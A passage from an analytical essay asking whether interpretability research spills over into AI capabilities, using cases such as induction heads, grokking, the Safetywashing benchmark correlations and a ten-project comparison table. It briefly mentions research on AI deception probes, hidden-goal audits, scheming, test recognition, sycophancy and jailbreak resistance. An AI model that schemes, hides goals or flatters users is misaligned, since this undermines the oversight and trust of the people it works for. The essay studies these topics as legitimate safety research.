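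The invented numbers from Baker's argument illustrate the possible effect. Assuming a 0.6 chance that someone tried each use, the expected capability gains were 2.4 for the general finding and 0.3 for the targeted one. If agents tried every use, these would rise to 4 and 0.5. The general finding would still produce eight times as many expected gains, but the difference would grow from 2.1 to 3.5. Agents might also notice uses that people overlook. If they raised the number of capability uses from eight to twelve for the general finding and from one to four for the targeted one, the expected gains would be 6 and 2, and the ratio would fall from eight to three.

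Agents could also make hints less valuable. If a company's agents can run every old memory test in a week, the company has less need for a paper like the one on induction heads to show which test matters. It might find a design like H3 almost as soon without the paper.

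## Do other features of a project predict spillover better than its target?

Most of the examples in this debate became famous because they spilled over. H3's designers credited interpretability research, someone wrote a forum post about it, and Baker made his argument in the comments. People rarely write about findings that no developer used. Suppose researchers had published 1,000 general findings and 200 findings about safety properties, and that five of the general findings and one of the safety findings had led to stronger models. People would know five times as many general examples, but the rate would be one in 200 for both. A fair comparison therefore has to include the findings that developers didn't use.

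### General findings with no known capability use

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how the smallest version of GPT-2, known as GPT-2 small, finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. The model finds it in roughly three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
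2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads copy the name that is left.

The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A few are backups that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name, and some are induction heads, which help detect the repetition. Interpretability researchers have often used the circuit to test their tools, but no developer seems to have used it to build a better or cheaper model. One likely reason is that GPT-2 small already got nearly all such sentences right. The paper explains how an existing model succeeds, whereas H3's designers learned from the induction head test what their models couldn't do.

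The 2023 analysis of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues is a second case. Their network had one layer and learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. For a long time it got the sums in its training data right and nearly all others wrong. Much later in training, it suddenly got the others right too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The team found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is 60 after a full turn, or 2 o'clock. The network adds angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

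cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The team also showed that this method develops gradually while the network still fails on new sums, and that the jump in accuracy comes as the network discards what it had memorised.

Training large models would cost less if developers could make such jumps happen earlier, but no developer of a large model seems to have credited this analysis with doing that. The closest to a credit is the acknowledgment quoted in *Interpretability externalities case study*, in which the Hyena team thanks Nanda's team, the researchers who first reported grokking, and Olsson and colleagues. The acknowledgment doesn't show what the Hyena team took from each paper. It seems fairest to count the grokking study as having no known capability use, though someone could reasonably disagree.

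### The claim that transparency research had almost no effect

In 2023, some people thought that cases like these were the rule. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Soares asked researchers to stop pushing the frontier of AI. One commenter replied that safety and capabilities research can't be cleanly separated, because a good interpretability tool is also a debugging tool, and developers who could see what their models were computing would improve them much faster. Another commenter asked for one substantial advance in the leading models that transparency research (roughly another name for interpretability) had decisively influenced, and wrote that the record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Someone then offered Hyena as the standard counterexample.

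Dan Hendrycks, who wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* with Mazeika, took the same position on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Dan H. He wrote that transparency "hasn't affected general capabilities" so far, and he read this as evidence that it helps safety more than capabilities.

Hyena doesn't meet the challenge as the commenter worded it, since no leading model of the time used it. Mamba comes closer. But the clean record has another problem, because a field can also avoid spillover by achieving little. In a later comment, Dan H thanked Nanda for being open about a change of direction and said he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, which was why he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities. If his scepticism was right, the clean record is poor evidence about how interpretability will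 affect capabilities once it works.

### Two ways to measure the balance of safety and capabilities

Hendrycks thinks common sense is too unreliable to settle such disputes, because deep learning so often surprises people. He prefers the paired measurements of safety and general ability that *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends. The paper calls the aim, loosely, improving a safety-capabilities ratio. It gives no formula, but the natural reading is

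ratio = gain on a safety measure / gain on a measure of general ability

Suppose a new method raises a model's score for detecting unusual images by 6 points and its ordinary recognition score by 2, a ratio of 3. Training a bigger model might raise both by 4, a ratio of 1. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that image models tend to get better at detecting unusual inputs as they become more accurate, so a safety method should get credit only for what it adds to that trend. They advise cautious researchers not to try to improve general ability at all, since many others are already doing so.

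Taken literally, the ratio can give odd results. A method that raises safety by 1 point and ability by 0.1 has a ratio of 10, so it ranks above a method that raises safety by 20 and ability by 4, which has a ratio of 5, though many people would prefer the second. If ability doesn't change at all, the ratio is infinite, however small the safety gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika mostly write about a "balance" instead, which avoids the arithmetic but gives no rule for choosing between two good methods.

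*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* makes a similar comparison that also includes what other people might do with the work. A forecaster needs to estimate this, but it can't be determined from a benchmark.

#### How *Safetywashing* separates safety from ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked on *Safetywashing*, whose first author is Richard Ren. It measures whether more capable models also tend to do better on a given safety benchmark. The team took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put them in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found PC₁, the mixture of tests along which the models differ most, and calculated

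capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

With only two tests that rise and fall together, PC₁ would give each a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first test and two above on the second would score 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 2 = 2.13. In the real data, this single score captured 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models. The last step was

capabilities correlation = corr(capability scores, safety benchmark scores)

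The correlation compares ranks, so it depends only on the order of the models. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, it is 0.8, or 80 percent. The team set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation, percent |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8 |
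| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

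QuALITY had the highest correlation with the capability score, and the biosecurity test had the lowest. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the team called correlations below 40 percent low. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability.

Small changes in a benchmark can greatly affect its correlation with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1 percent. The Brier score is the sum of two parts, only one of which measures calibration. The other shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model looks better calibrated.

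ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both about morality, but ETHICS tests what a model knows and MACHIAVELLI tests what it tends to do. Ren and his co-authors mention this distinction but warn against relying on it, without measurement, to conclude that research on knowledge will spill over and research on tendencies won't.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. ANLI, a set of language problems that people wrote to fool the models of its day, may once have measured something separate from ability, but by 2024 its correlation with ability was 81.5 percent.

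#### Why neither method measures the spread of an idea

The ratio covers only the model being studied, and the correlation compares only finished models, so neither measures what other people build after reading a paper. Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads would not affect either measure, because it didn't change any model's score.

A high correlation mostly shows that stronger models do better on the safety test, not that safety research makes models stronger. Developers can raise a QuALITY score by training a larger model, without using any safety research. A forecaster can still use the correlation as a clue, because research that raises a closely correlated score may well do so by raising ability. *Safetywashing* leaves out transparency, however, because the area has no well-established benchmarks.

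### Four rival predictors

In the illustration of Baker's argument, expected gains depended on how many uses a finding has, how likely people are to try each use and how likely each use is to work. A project's target is an indirect guide to all three. The following four features might be more direct guides.

**Whether the product can guide training or design.** Some projects produce something that a developer can use to build or run a model without making a further discovery, such as a test that exposes a weakness, a list of the attention heads that need a full cache, or a reward. The indirect-object circuit doesn't provide this. The feature is a plausible predictor of spillover almost by definition, but a product's usefulness is easier to judge after someone has used it. Olsson and colleagues published an explanation of in-context learning, but it was Fu and colleagues who saw that a test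 based on it would show what state space models lacked.

A project may be more likely to spill over if it studies a model close to deployed ones, because a finding about a tiny network may not hold in a large one. This was much of the reason for expecting little from the grokking study. But ideas from small models often carry over to large ones. A network trained only on Othello games inspired inference-time intervention, and H3's designers used two-layer models to identify the problem it addresses. Safety researchers, meanwhile, often need full-size models because small ones don't show behaviours such as scheming or recognising tests. So safety projects may study models closer to deployed ones even if general projects spill over more.

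**Commercial demand** is whether ordinary customers would pay for an improvement in whatever the project studies, even in a model they knew to be safe. This is similar to the test for sorting projects by target, which is whether a finding would still be *interesting* if the model were safe. But the two tests can give different answers. For example, modular addition in a toy network is interesting but has no market, while truthfulness matters for safety and has an enormous market. Demand from AI companies is a worse guide than demand from customers, because Google DeepMind wanted probes for cyberattacks enough to deploy them, yet the probes did not make Gemini more capable.

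**The property's correlation with general capability.** This correlation is the only rival to a project's target that anyone has measured systematically, and some of the evidence for it comes from outside interpretability. Researchers on scalable oversight have used QuALITY and the science benchmark GPQA in their experiments. Scores on both correlate strongly with general capability, at 88.8 percent for QuALITY and 77.7 percent for GPQA. *Safetywashing* argues that many scalable oversight methods are general capability improvements under another name, and that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" for work on better mathematical reasoning. Baker had also predicted, using a quite different argument, that scalable oversight would do more for capabilities than for alignment. However, this correlation is hard to measure for some interpretability targets, because there is no standard benchmark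 for having a hidden goal and attention heads don't have benchmark scores.

### Ten cases

The table below applies these features to five projects with a general target and five with a safety target. The ten are not a random sample of interpretability research. The author chose them, and made the yes-or-no judgements, knowing how each project had turned out. "Tracks ability" means that stronger models do noticeably better at the thing studied. For safety properties, its entries follow the nearest benchmark in *Safetywashing* if one exists. The rest are guesses of the kind that Ren and his co-authors distrust.

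| Project | Target | Guides training or design | Close to deployed models | Demand | Tracks ability | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | General | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval heads | General | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MLP blocks as words | General | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect-object circuit | General | No | No | No | No | No |
| Grokking | General | No | No | No | Yes | No |
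| *Representation Engineering* (honesty) | Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Features as Rewards* | Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo's deception probe | Safety | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden-goal audit | Safety | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Persona vectors | Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The entry "MLP blocks as words" refers to the work by Geva and colleagues that cut computation by 20 percent. It counts as spillover even though the same team found that use. The two truthfulness projects count because users got more correct answers. The deception probe and persona vectors both get a "yes" for guiding training, because a developer could use the probe as a reward and filter data with the vectors, although neither seems to have produced a stronger model. Persona vectors also get a "yes" for demand because customers dislike flattery and invented facts.

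The next table shows how often projects with and without each feature spilled over. The last column counts how many projects a forecaster would get right by predicting spillover when the feature is present and no spillover when it's absent.

| Feature | Spillover with it | Spillover without it | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General target | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Guides training or design | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 8 of 10 |
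| Close to deployed models | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Commercial demand | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 9 of 10 |
| Tracks ability | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 9 of 10 |

A forecaster who always predicted "no spillover" would be right for five of the ten projects, and knowing the target adds one correct prediction. That gain is no better than luck, because if the five spillovers were distributed at random among the projects, the general group would get three or more of them exactly half the time.

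Demand seems to predict spillover much better than a project's target does. All five spillovers came from the six projects with demand, which would happen by chance only about 2.4 percent of the time (6 of 252 possible arrangements). But that figure assumes demand was judged without knowing the outcomes, and the author knew them. Demand and tracking ability also match in eight of the ten cases, so this sample can't show which of them matters. The two features may be close to the same thing, because customers mostly want more capable models.

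### How few changes would reverse the result

The comparison by target is extremely fragile. Efficiency researchers helped to find the retrieval heads, so a sceptic could call the resulting savings ordinary capabilities research. Without that spillover, two of the five projects in each group spilled over. If the sceptic also dismisses the 20 percent saving from the MLP study, because engineers already had better ways to skip layers, only one general project spilled over, compared with two safety projects, which is the reverse of what Baker predicted.

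Other changes would help him. Hallucination is arguably not a safety property, so *Features as Rewards* could move to the general group. Four of six general projects would then have spillovers, compared with one of four safety projects. If the groups stay as they are, counting the Hyena acknowledgment as a use of the grokking study would raise the general group from three of five to four of five.

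The most important judgement is about the two truthfulness projects. Both drew out knowledge that the model already had. Someone who thinks a capability gain requires new knowledge or skill would score both as "no", and the ranking of the predictors changes:

| Feature | Correct predictions, truthfulness gains counted | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| General target | 6 | 8 |
| Guides training or design | 8 | 6 |
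| Close to deployed models | 6 | 4 |
| Commercial demand | 9 | 7 |
| Tracks ability | 9 | 7 |

Target is now the best predictor of spillover, so demand's apparent advantage rests on two cases and on a disagreement about what "capability" means. People who care about what a user can get out of a model should give more weight to demand. Target predicts spillover better under the narrower definition, which counts only new knowledge or skill. But that definition is harder to apply consistently, because the savings from retrieval heads and from the MLP study didn't give any model new knowledge or skill either, and they count only because the definition of spillover includes lower costs.

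A comparison of five projects of each kind depends as much on which projects are chosen as on how they are scored. Most general findings are more like the indirect-object circuit than like induction heads, and a random sample would probably contain few spillovers of any kind. Finding enough of them to compare the predictors might take hundreds of papers. The comparison would also be more reliable if one group scored new papers on all five features at publication, before their later uses were known, and another group looked for capability uses a few years later without seeing the scores.
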